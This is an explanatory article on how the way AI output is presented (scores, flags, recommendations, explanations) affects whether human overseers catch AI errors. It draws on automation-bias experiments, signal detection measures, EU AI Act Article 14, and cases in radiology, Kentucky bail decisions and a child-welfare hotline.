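# Does the format of AI output decide whether human oversight works?

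## What overseers are shown and why they defer

Human oversight of AI means that a person can accept, change or reject a system's output before it takes effect. That person, the overseer, may be a radiologist reading a scan, a caseworker deciding a benefit claim or a moderator judging a post. Overseers see the output in a format that a designer chose, such as a number, a warning, a list or a paragraph of reasoning, and they rarely see the computation behind it. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on whether the format changes how often people catch a system's mistakes.

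Medical diagnosis shows how much choice designers have in presenting AI output. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Some worked alone. The others also saw the output of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model already several generations old, in one of three formats: a single best guess, a list of the five likeliest diagnoses in order, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The single guess averaged about 63 words, the list 209 and the reasoning 189. The researchers left the model's errors in, and the single guess was wrong in a quarter of the cases. The radiologists with AI help therefore all had to use what was right in the output and disregard what was wrong, but the information they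 had for doing so depended on the format.

Designers have more options than these. Suppose a system examines a chest CT for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologist might see any of the following outputs, all from the same computation.

| Format | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|
| Score | Embolism score: 81 out of 100 |
| Flag | A coloured box around one artery, or an alert in the list of waiting scans |
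| Recommended action | Start a blood thinner |
| Ranked list | 1. Pulmonary embolism; 2. Pneumonia; 3. Image artefact |
| Probability | Chance of embolism: 81% |
| Explanation | Embolism, because contrast dye fails to fill part of the lower right artery |
| Abstention | No result: confidence is below the 90% this hospital requires |

A score and a probability can look alike but mean different things. A score of 81 may mean only that this scan ranks above one that scored 70, while a probability of 81% means that about 81 of every 100 scans with that figure should show a clot. A flag shows only whether the number was above or below a cutoff. A recommended action also reflects a judgement about whether the danger of the clot outweighs the danger of the drug. These formats are all in use or being tested in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, covers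 software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, suggested categories for mammograms, and hospital alerts for sepsis.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

An overseer has to decide without knowing whether the AI's output is right, and can go wrong in two ways. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines over-reliance as failing to correct the AI when it is wrong. Under-reliance is failing to accept its output when it is right. Any decision that departs from the output is an override, and an overseer who overrides a wrong output has caught an error. Recovering from the error also requires reaching the right answer. A radiologist who rejects the AI's "embolism" and writes "pneumonia" for a patient with a tumour has caught the error but not recovered from it.

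Over-reliance is the more common failure in experiments, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, and it can be severe. Sánchez describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside categories that they believed came from an AI. When the suggested category was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, so the study shows that experts are susceptible but gives little indication of how often this happens in a clinic.

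Under-reliance gets less attention. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* links frequent, unspecific alerts to alert fatigue and low trust. About 88% of the alerts from one widely deployed sepsis model in Sánchez's review were false. Clinicians who understandably ignore such alerts will also miss the true ones. A trial of diagnostic reasoning may also show under-reliance. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial paper suggests, among other explanations, that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that clashed with their first impression, but the trial did not test this.

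Both failures differ from misplaced trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that trust guides people's intention to rely on a system, but time pressure and workload also affect what they do. A doctor at the end of a long shift can accept the output of a system they distrust. A drop in one failure also doesn't prove that oversight has improved, because an overseer who rejects every output never over-relies. A useful measure has to assess separately how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones (their sensitivity) and how much doubt they need before overriding an output (their override threshold).

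### Automation bias

Research on these failures began with machines much simpler than language models. Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised cockpits on flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They used "automation bias" for the errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of searching and checking for themselves.

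*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguished errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid failed to announce it, from errors of commission, where people follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. She had 80 students use a simplified flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The students with the aid knew that it could err and that the gauges and map could not. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

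Even so, the aided students handled 88.67% of all events correctly, against 83.68% without the aid. They did better on the many events where the aid worked and worse on the few where it did not. Anyone judging an oversight arrangement by average accuracy could therefore miss a fall in the number of errors people catch.

Omission errors occur in medicine too. In a small study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided, but 39% when assisted by an AI that had missed those cancers. The readers had taken the absence of a flag to mean there was no cancer. Part of the reason may be divided attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the earlier experiments, found that operators grow complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick did for Skitka's students.

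### When checking pays

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that deference is a choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the AI's answer when the effort is not worth it.

Let p be the chance that the AI is right, c the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the loss avoided by finding it, and k the cost of checking. An overseer who accepts without looking expects to lose (1 − p) × L per case. One who checks pays k every time and still suffers the loss when the AI is wrong and the check misses it, for a total of k + (1 − p) × (1 − c) × L. Checking is the cheaper policy when

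(1 − p) × c × L > k

If p = 0.95, c = 0.6, L = 100 and k = 3, with L and k in the same units, the left side is 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3, so the overseer breaks even. If the AI improves to p = 0.98, the left side falls to 1.2, and checking is no longer worthwhile unless its cost drops below 1.2. A more skilled overseer would not change this, since even a perfect check (c = 1) would save only 2 per case. Over 1,000 cases, this AI makes 20 errors. Checking every case would find 12 of them and save 1,200, at a cost of 3,000.

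By the definition above, an overseer who stops checking at that point over-relies in 20 of every thousand cases. The overseer has still reasoned correctly, because they had to choose a policy before knowing the outcomes used to score each case.

The inequality leaves out the chance that checking leads the overseer to override a right answer. Suppose this happens in 2% of the cases where the AI is right, and each wrong override also brings a loss of 100. At p = 0.95, this reduces the gain from checking by 1.9 per case, from 3 to 1.1. The inequality also leaves out the option of doing the task alone. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes that option, with people choosing between unchecked use, checked use and working alone. It treats collective over-reliance as a population switching from checked to unchecked use.

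Whether deferring makes sense also depends on whose loss is counted. A missed embolism might be a loss of 100 for the patient but only 20 for the hurried radiologist. With the first set of numbers, a check is then worth 0.6 to the radiologist, while the burden of doing it is still 3, so deferring can be better for the radiologist even when it is worse for the patient.

How far this account can replace explanations based on bias is open to dispute. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes over-reliance as typically unintentional, which conflicts with calling it "strategic". Vasconcelos and colleagues allow that the weighing may be subconscious. That removes the conflict but makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can always attribute unexplained deference to some unseen burden. Skitka's students are hard for the account to explain. Glancing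 at a gauge took little effort, and on average they thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. A defender could reply that they had only course credit at stake and that every glance took their eyes off the moving target. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support the account's prediction that over-reliance should fall when checking gets easier or a right answer becomes more valuable.

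### What a format can change

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. In the inequality above, the first kind mainly affects c and k, and the second mainly affects the overseer's estimate of p.

A probability, or a score whose meaning the overseer has learned, can show how p varies from case to case. Suppose that the AI with p = 0.98 makes 15 of its 20 errors in 100 doubtful cases out of the 1,000. For those 100 cases p is 0.85 and a check is worth 9, three times its cost. For the other 900 a check is worth about 0.33. An overseer who checks only the 100 doubtful cases spends 300 and saves 900, whereas checking everything lost money. This depends on the stated numbers matching the real error rates. Abstention also separates out the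 doubtful cases, and it leaves the overseer no answer to accept in them. It raises p to above 0.99 in the remaining cases, which weakens the reason to check those.

A flag mostly lowers k, because it shows the overseer where to look. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped doctors detect cancers and polyps but has not clearly helped them with open-ended diagnosis. Inspecting a marked region takes little effort, while checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He calls this a hypothesis, and none of the trials he reviews tested it. Searching the unmarked parts of the image still takes as much effort as before, and the overseer may feel less need to do it.

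When the AI recommends an action, k stays high because the overseer has to reconstruct both the diagnosis and the weighing of treatments. The recommendation may also make overriding the AI feel riskier. Sánchez notes that a clinician who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information, just as one who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for misdiagnosis.

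A ranked list shows the overseer alternatives, which could raise c and should help with recovery, provided that the right answer is on the list, but it takes longer to read. Explanations are the hardest format to assess. A good one points to something the overseer can verify quickly, which lowers k or raises c. But Vasconcelos and colleagues observe that in much earlier research, checking the explanation took about as much effort as checking the task itself. For instance, reading an AI's argument about a passage was roughly as much work as reading the passage. The mere presence of an explanation may also increase trust, which raises the overseer's estimate of p without changing the true p.

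Some changes to the screen affect none of the four terms. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half of the participants. The added word had no effect on either kind of error.

### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (which the Act calls "automation bias"), interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed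 in the Act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

Article 14 prescribes no particular format and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Skitka's second experiment gives some support to its awareness requirement. Students who learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The Article also generally requires two people to verify a remote biometric identification match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka found no benefit from a second crew member, but her pairs watched the same simulator together, so the result does not show whether two independent checks would work better.

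## Measuring whether overseers catch errors

Article 14 leaves organisations to choose their own measure of whether oversight works. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The easiest figures to collect are how often overseers agree with the AI, how much they say they trust it, and how often the final decision is right, but all three can rise while overseers catch fewer errors.

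### Agreement, trust and accuracy

An agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's output. A high rate may mean that the AI is nearly always right, or that nobody is checking. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied considerably between studies. Counting how often people change their minds after seeing the output doesn't show whether they catch errors either, because the count includes both changes that correct a mistake and changes that introduce one.

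Trust ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Even a perfect correlation would only predict how often people follow the AI, and an overseer needs to follow it only when it is right. Overseers' confidence is also an unreliable measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent, an AI that writes software with little supervision. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them.

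The accuracy of the final decisions is closer to what an organisation cares about. But *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy can rise simply because people follow the AI more. Suppose that an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no cases and that the overseer picks outputs to override at random. If the overseer follows 70% of the outputs, 58% of the final decisions will be right. If the overseer follows 90% of them, 66% will be right, even though the overseer is no better at spotting errors.

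Equal accuracy can also hide differences in how people decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found similar overall accuracy across several designs, but those built around an AI recommendation led people to require less evidence before deciding.

### Separating right overrides from wrong ones

A better record separates overrides of correct AI answers from overrides of wrong ones. Suppose an organisation tries three formats on the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is wrong on 100 of them.

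| | Format A | Format B | Format C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden, out of 100 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Right outputs overridden, out of 900 | 45 | 135 | 27 |
| Agreement with the AI | 92.5% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
| Final errors | 115 | 185 | 77 |

The final errors are the wrong outputs that overseers accepted plus the right outputs that they overrode. With format A, that is 70 + 45 = 115. The AI alone would have made 100 errors, so overseers add 15 errors with format A and many more with format B. They reduce errors only with format C. The agreement rates are almost identical for A and C, so they don't show whether oversight reduces errors.

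In yes-or-no cases, overseers reduce the number of errors only if more than half of their overrides are right. The share of overrides that are right is 40% with format A, 27% with B and 65% with C.

This count treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but often one is worse. With format B, overseers catch 20 more errors than with format A, but they also override 90 more correct outputs. B is therefore better if accepting a wrong output does more than 4.5 times as much harm as overriding a right one. That could easily be true in cancer screening, where a missed tumour may be fatal and a false alarm leads to another scan.

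In a yes-or-no case, overseers who catch an error also recover from it, because only one other answer is available. When there are more possible answers, a test has to count recoveries separately from catches. Suppose format C's overseers still catch 50 errors but find the right answer for only 30 of them. They then end up with 97 final errors, which removes nearly all of the format's advantage over the AI alone. The other 20 catches may still be useful if a rejected output leads to a second opinion.

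### Sensitivity and the override threshold

Overseers who saw format B caught more errors than those who saw format A. They may have been better at recognising errors, or they may have overridden more outputs whether or not they were wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, can tell these explanations apart. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to human oversight.

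In this theory, every output leaves the overseer with some amount of doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but some right outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The simplest version assumes that doubt about right outputs follows a bell curve, and that doubt about wrong outputs follows another of the same width, centred at a higher level of doubt. The overseer overrides an output when doubt passes a level called the override threshold. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that a person with a d′ of zero cannot distinguish the two kinds of case.

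The two override rates are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs overridden) − z(share of right outputs overridden)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes −0.52 and 5% becomes −1.64. The threshold, c, is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed, so a higher c means the overseer needs more doubt before overriding.

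| | z, wrong outputs | z, right outputs | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | −0.52 | −1.64 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Format B | 0 | −1.04 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Format C | 0 | −1.88 | 1.88 | 0.94 |

Overseers using format B are no better than those using format A at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but they have a lower threshold for overriding. If format A's overseers had overridden readily enough to catch 50 errors, as format B's did, they would have wrongly overridden about 118 right outputs, compared with 135 for format B. Only the overseers using format C are better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

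Adjusting the threshold would do little to improve results with format A. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, its overseers would do best to override only the 13 or so outputs, out of 1,000, that raise the most doubt. That would leave about 97 errors, three fewer than the AI makes alone. The best threshold is lower when a missed error is worse than a wrong override. An organisation can try to move the threshold with instructions or incentives, so a format's effect on sensitivity matters more than its effect on the threshold.

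Experiments suggest that sensitivity is often low. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.43.

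The same analysis shows that the threshold can also matter a great deal. In one dataset, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done better simply by following the AI more often.

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* used signal detection theory in two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. The information people received beforehand and the way the screen presented the material both significantly affected how well they detected errors.

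In a small test, an overseer may override every wrong output, such as four out of four. The formula then needs a correction, because z is infinite for a share of 100%. A common one adds 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the number of cases, so 4 out of 4 becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction to measure how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones.

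### A real case: four displays of the same advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy and error-catching moved in different directions. The researchers asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The model had assessed every car three times: from the photographs, from specifications such as mileage and age, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and some groups saw more. The researchers chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right for exactly 75% of them.

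| What participants saw | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs overridden | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| All three verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Combined verdict with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, each with an explanation | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The researchers call the share of right final decisions "appropriate reliance". It rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the richest because participants followed more of the AI's right outputs, which were three times as common as its errors. They also overrode fewer of the errors. These rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the plainest display and 0.38 for the richest, a difference well within the range of chance. The threshold c went from about 0.31 to 0.56. The displays therefore changed how often people followed the advice, with no detectable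 change in how well they told good advice from bad. Every group scored below the 75% it would have reached by accepting every output.

Much of the change came from listings where the photograph and specification verdicts agreed. When participants could see that agreement, they overrode 25.0% of the wrong outputs, compared with 37.5% when they could not. Seeing a conflict between the verdicts made almost no difference. The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that an output was correct. Participants had no way of knowing this. In a system whose agreeing verdicts were more reliable, the same display might raise sensitivity.

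The evidence that participants followed more correct outputs is stronger than the evidence that they caught fewer errors. Each person saw only four wrong outputs, and the overall differences between the four groups on those cases could be due to chance (p = 0.218). The drop is clearer between the groups that saw only one verdict, which caught 41.9% of errors, and those that saw all three, which caught 35.8% (p = 0.040). There is no evidence that any display helped people catch more errors.

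### What the overseer would have decided alone

A person who follows a right output may have relied on it, or may have had the same answer in mind already. Override rates cannot distinguish these. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before they see the AI's output, and for a final answer afterwards. They then calculate two shares:

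- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept that answer.

They tested these measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Trust was nearly the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour.

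Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI, because that alone would have lowered self-reliance too. By a rough estimate from the signal-detection formula, relative self-reliance would have dropped to about 63% if sensitivity had stayed the same. The measured value was 69.5%, but its standard error is about three points and the other figures are also uncertain, so the result supports their argument but doesn't settle it.

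*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) suggests that explanations changed how readily people accepted AI advice more than how well they judged it. Explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance (switching to the AI's correct answer after an initial mistake) than explanations based on features of the case. But they produced lower relative self-reliance (keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong) than no explanation at all.

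These measures leave out every case in which the person's first answer agreed with the AI, including those where both were wrong. An overseer who makes the same mistakes as the AI could therefore score perfectly on both measures and let all of the shared errors through. Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may stick to their first answer, and that in many real decisions people don't give a separate answer before seeing the AI's output.

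Results are harder to compare across studies because researchers use different terms for the same behavior. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, a person who sticks to a wrong answer despite correct advice shows "under-reliance", "incorrect self-reliance" or "detrimental self-reliance", depending on the scheme. Studies that publish the underlying counts let readers calculate whichever measure they need.

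### Baselines and controls

Studies of oversight should compare overseers' performance with that of people working without the AI and that of the AI alone. The first comparison shows whether the AI helps the people, and the second shows whether the people help the AI. Overseers who beat both have achieved complementary performance. Human-AI teams on average did not achieve this across 106 experiments cited by Mishra and colleagues. A test of a format also needs a control group that sees the AI's plain answer. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of the answer for an effect of the format.

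*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) included both human baselines. Participants judged from photographs whether the fat content of meals was above a certain percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. People without the AI got 46% right, people with its plain answer 68%, and people who also saw an explanation 74%. Without the plain-answer group, the explanations would have appeared to add 28 points, when 22 of those came from the answer. Accepting every AI answer would have scored 75%, one point more than the group with explanations.

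### Real decisions instead of proxy tasks

Buçinca and colleagues mainly criticized the proxy task, a shortcut that was common in research on explanations. Participants in a proxy task look at an explanation and predict what the AI will decide, rather than making the decision themselves. Their predictions are supposed to show how well they understand the AI.

Buçinca and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation in the meal experiment, using both a proxy task and actual decisions. One explanation showed four meals that the AI identified as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 62% of participants preferred the AI that showed similar meals. When other participants made the actual decisions, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and most trusted it more. Yet when the AI was wrong, people answered 63% of questions correctly with the similar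 meals and only 48% with the ingredients.

In the proxy task, participants happened to prefer the format with which people resisted more errors. But they scored 64% on that task with both formats, so their scores did not reveal the difference. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They think the two tasks gave different results because a proxy task forces people to study the AI's explanation, while someone making a decision can glance at it or skip it.

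Asking people to think aloud may make them behave as they would in a proxy task. In a follow-up study, 11 people talked through their decisions, and eight preferred the similar meals, as participants in the proxy task had. A tester who wants to know how overseers normally behave should probably watch them work in silence and interview them afterwards.

### Realistic error rates

Researchers often show participants far more errors than the system normally makes, because a test with few errors gives little information about how well people catch them. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

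Testing at an unrealistic error rate can reverse the verdict on a format. Suppose someone tests format A on 1,000 cases of which the AI gets 500 wrong, and overseers override the same shares as before, 30% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. They finish with 375 errors against the AI's 500, so the format appears to work well. At the real error rate of 10%, the same override rates produce 115 errors against the AI's 100. Even format C adds errors if the AI is accurate enough. If the AI makes only 20 errors in 1,000 cases, format C's overseers catch 10 of them but override about 29 right outputs, which nearly doubles the total to 39. If both kinds of error matter equally and override rates stay the same, format C helps only when the AI's error rate is above about 5.7%.

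An analyst could take the override rates from a test with many errors and recalculate the result for the real error rate. That works only if people behave the same way when errors are rare, and they probably don't. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that when targets are rarer, people who label data miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. The participants were not overseeing an AI, but if the same holds for overseers, a test with many errors will overstate the share they catch at work.

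### Planted errors and the size of a test

To calculate any of these rates, a tester has to know which outputs are wrong, and can make sure of this by planting known errors among the cases. Buçinca and colleagues put the AI's six errors at the same positions in a series of 24 questions for every participant. But invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than a system's real errors. Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem by using cases that their model had actually got wrong. An organisation can do the same with errors from its own records. If it plants them in live work, it also needs a way to withdraw them before anyone acts on them.

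At realistic AI error rates, a test needs many cases to show whether one format helps overseers catch more errors than another. Suppose overseers catch 30% of errors with one format and 50% with another. By a standard calculation, a test needs about 90 wrong outputs per format to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and about 350 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the test needs about 900 cases per format for the larger difference and 3,500 for the smaller. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, it needs about 4,500 and 17,500. The true requirements are higher, because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other. A small trial that finds no difference in errors caught may have included too few wrong outputs to have much chance of detecting one.

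Giving each participant more cases is the easy way to reach such numbers, but it may change how participants behave. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had participants work out the occupations of 50 people from short biographies, with an AI's prediction above each one. One prediction in every block of five was wrong. Over the series, participants generally accepted more of the wrong predictions and spent less time on each biography.

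Fatigue is an obvious explanation, but people may also come to trust an AI more as they use it, however the work is divided up. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by giving some participants the blocks in sessions at least an hour apart. The results were unclear. Only 47 people took part, and those in the separate sessions complained about the number of sessions. A test should therefore last about as long as an overseer's normal stretch of work, with the errors spread evenly through it, to show whether the catch rate falls towards the end.

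## Choosing between a score, a flag and a recommended action

Many AI systems compute a number for each case. Designers can show overseers that number, sort it into a category, raise a flag when it passes a cut-off, or turn it into an instruction. The last three options make the output quicker to read, but they also remove information that could help an overseer notice a mistake.

### From a number to an instruction

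Converting a score into a category or a recommendation hides information, as bail hearings in Kentucky show. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must deposit money to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the risk score that the state used from 2011 to 2013, which added up points from 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and the lack of a verified means of support added 1. Judges saw only whether the total counted as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 the state legislature added a recommendation to set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk.

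| Score, out of 24 | Category the judge saw | Recommendation from June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low | No money bail |
| 6 | Moderate | No money bail |
| 13 | Moderate | No money bail |
| 14 | High | None |

The score already omits the reasons behind it. A defendant whose only risk factor is a pending case scores 7, and so does a defendant with no pending case who has missed a court date, has earlier misdemeanour and felony convictions, and has no settled local address.

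A judge who sees only the category can't tell how close the defendant is to a cut-off. Scores of 6 and 13 look identical, while 13 and 14 look different, even though the extra point may mean only that nobody could verify the defendant's income. The judge would need the score to know when a small mistake in the inputs would change the result.

The recommendation is the same for low and moderate risk, and it adds a judgement about what to do. "Moderate risk" is a prediction that researchers can check against what defendants later do. "No money bail" also depends on how much misconduct a state will accept to keep people out of jail. A judge who overrides it may doubt the prediction or disagree with the policy, and researchers cannot tell which from a count of overrides.

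Kentucky's judges already had defendants' risk categories when a law introduced the recommendation, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could estimate the effect of the recommendation itself. Just before the law, judges released only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Lenient decisions for these groups then rose by about half. Some of that rise may have come from judges who began considering the categories only when the law required it. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions to the recommendation, for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

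Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judges' share of the blame, because a judge could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. This fits the earlier account that people weigh the downsides when deciding whether to defer, since the recommendation made a mistake less harmful to the judge without changing the risk to the public. The estimate measures how often judges were lenient, not whether they became better at deciding whom to release. A recommendation backed by state law may also have more influence than the same words from a software company.

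### Who sets the cut-off

Kentucky's elected legislature chose which groups should go free without money bail, but a cut-off often comes from a company or research team that had other conditions in mind. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested the effect of using such a cut-off in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Three breast radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read mammograms from 758 women without AI. After a six-week break, they read them again with a commercial system that scored each scan from 0 to 100, marked suspicious areas and flagged scans at a cut-off of 40. An earlier study had set that cut-off for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but half of the women in this experiment had cancer.

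| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 14% |
| AI's own flags | 69% | 4% |

When the radiologists used the AI, their cut-off moved towards its own. They also got better at telling cancers from healthy scans, with d′ (calculated for this report) rising from about 1.3 to about 1.8. But they became more reluctant to recall anyone. Of the 174 individual readings that changed after they saw the AI's output, 168 went from positive to negative. The final decisions missed 39 cancers that the same team had caught without the AI, and caught 16 that the team had missed.

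Whoever sets the cut-off therefore decides when a flag appears and also influences how much suspicion the overseers need before they act. A hospital that used this system on high-risk patients would probably want a lower cut-off. However, the radiologists saw the score, the flag and the marks together, so the experiment cannot show which of them had this effect.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

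*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies how professionals responded in real decisions when a fault in a working system produced wrong scores. The professionals were hotline call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20. For each child, one model estimated the chance that the authorities would later place the child outside the home, and another estimated the chance of a further report. The screen showed only the highest score from either model for any child in the case, so workers who saw a 16 could not tell from it which child was at risk or of what.

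The county also attached an instruction to some scores. If any child scored 18 or more for placement outside the home, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The fault made some live database queries return zero, so the models worked from incomplete histories. Some other inputs changed as staff learned more about the adults in a case. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some differed enough to add or remove the mandatory label. The analysis covered 11,802 reports. It left out reports that the law required the county to investigate or that belonged to an open investigation.

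| What workers saw | What the recalculation showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| Mandatory label | The label was wrong | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 | The score was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | The score was right or too high | About 30% |

Workers did respond to the tool. They still investigated about 45% of all reports after it was introduced, but the share they investigated among cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. They also recognised serious cases despite low scores, investigating those that deserved the label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

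A recalculated score is still a prediction, so agreement with it doesn't prove that the workers were right. The outcomes of the investigations are better evidence. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11–15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were worse at spotting exaggerated risk. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases with a wrong mandatory label and 34% of all cases with the label. These rates give a d′ of only about 0.24, a slight underestimate because the 34% includes the wrong labels. For scores of 11–15, the same formula gives a d′ of about 0.8 for telling underestimated cases from the rest. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged overrides, but the overestimates and underestimates may also have differed in size, so the format is only one possible reason for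 the gap.

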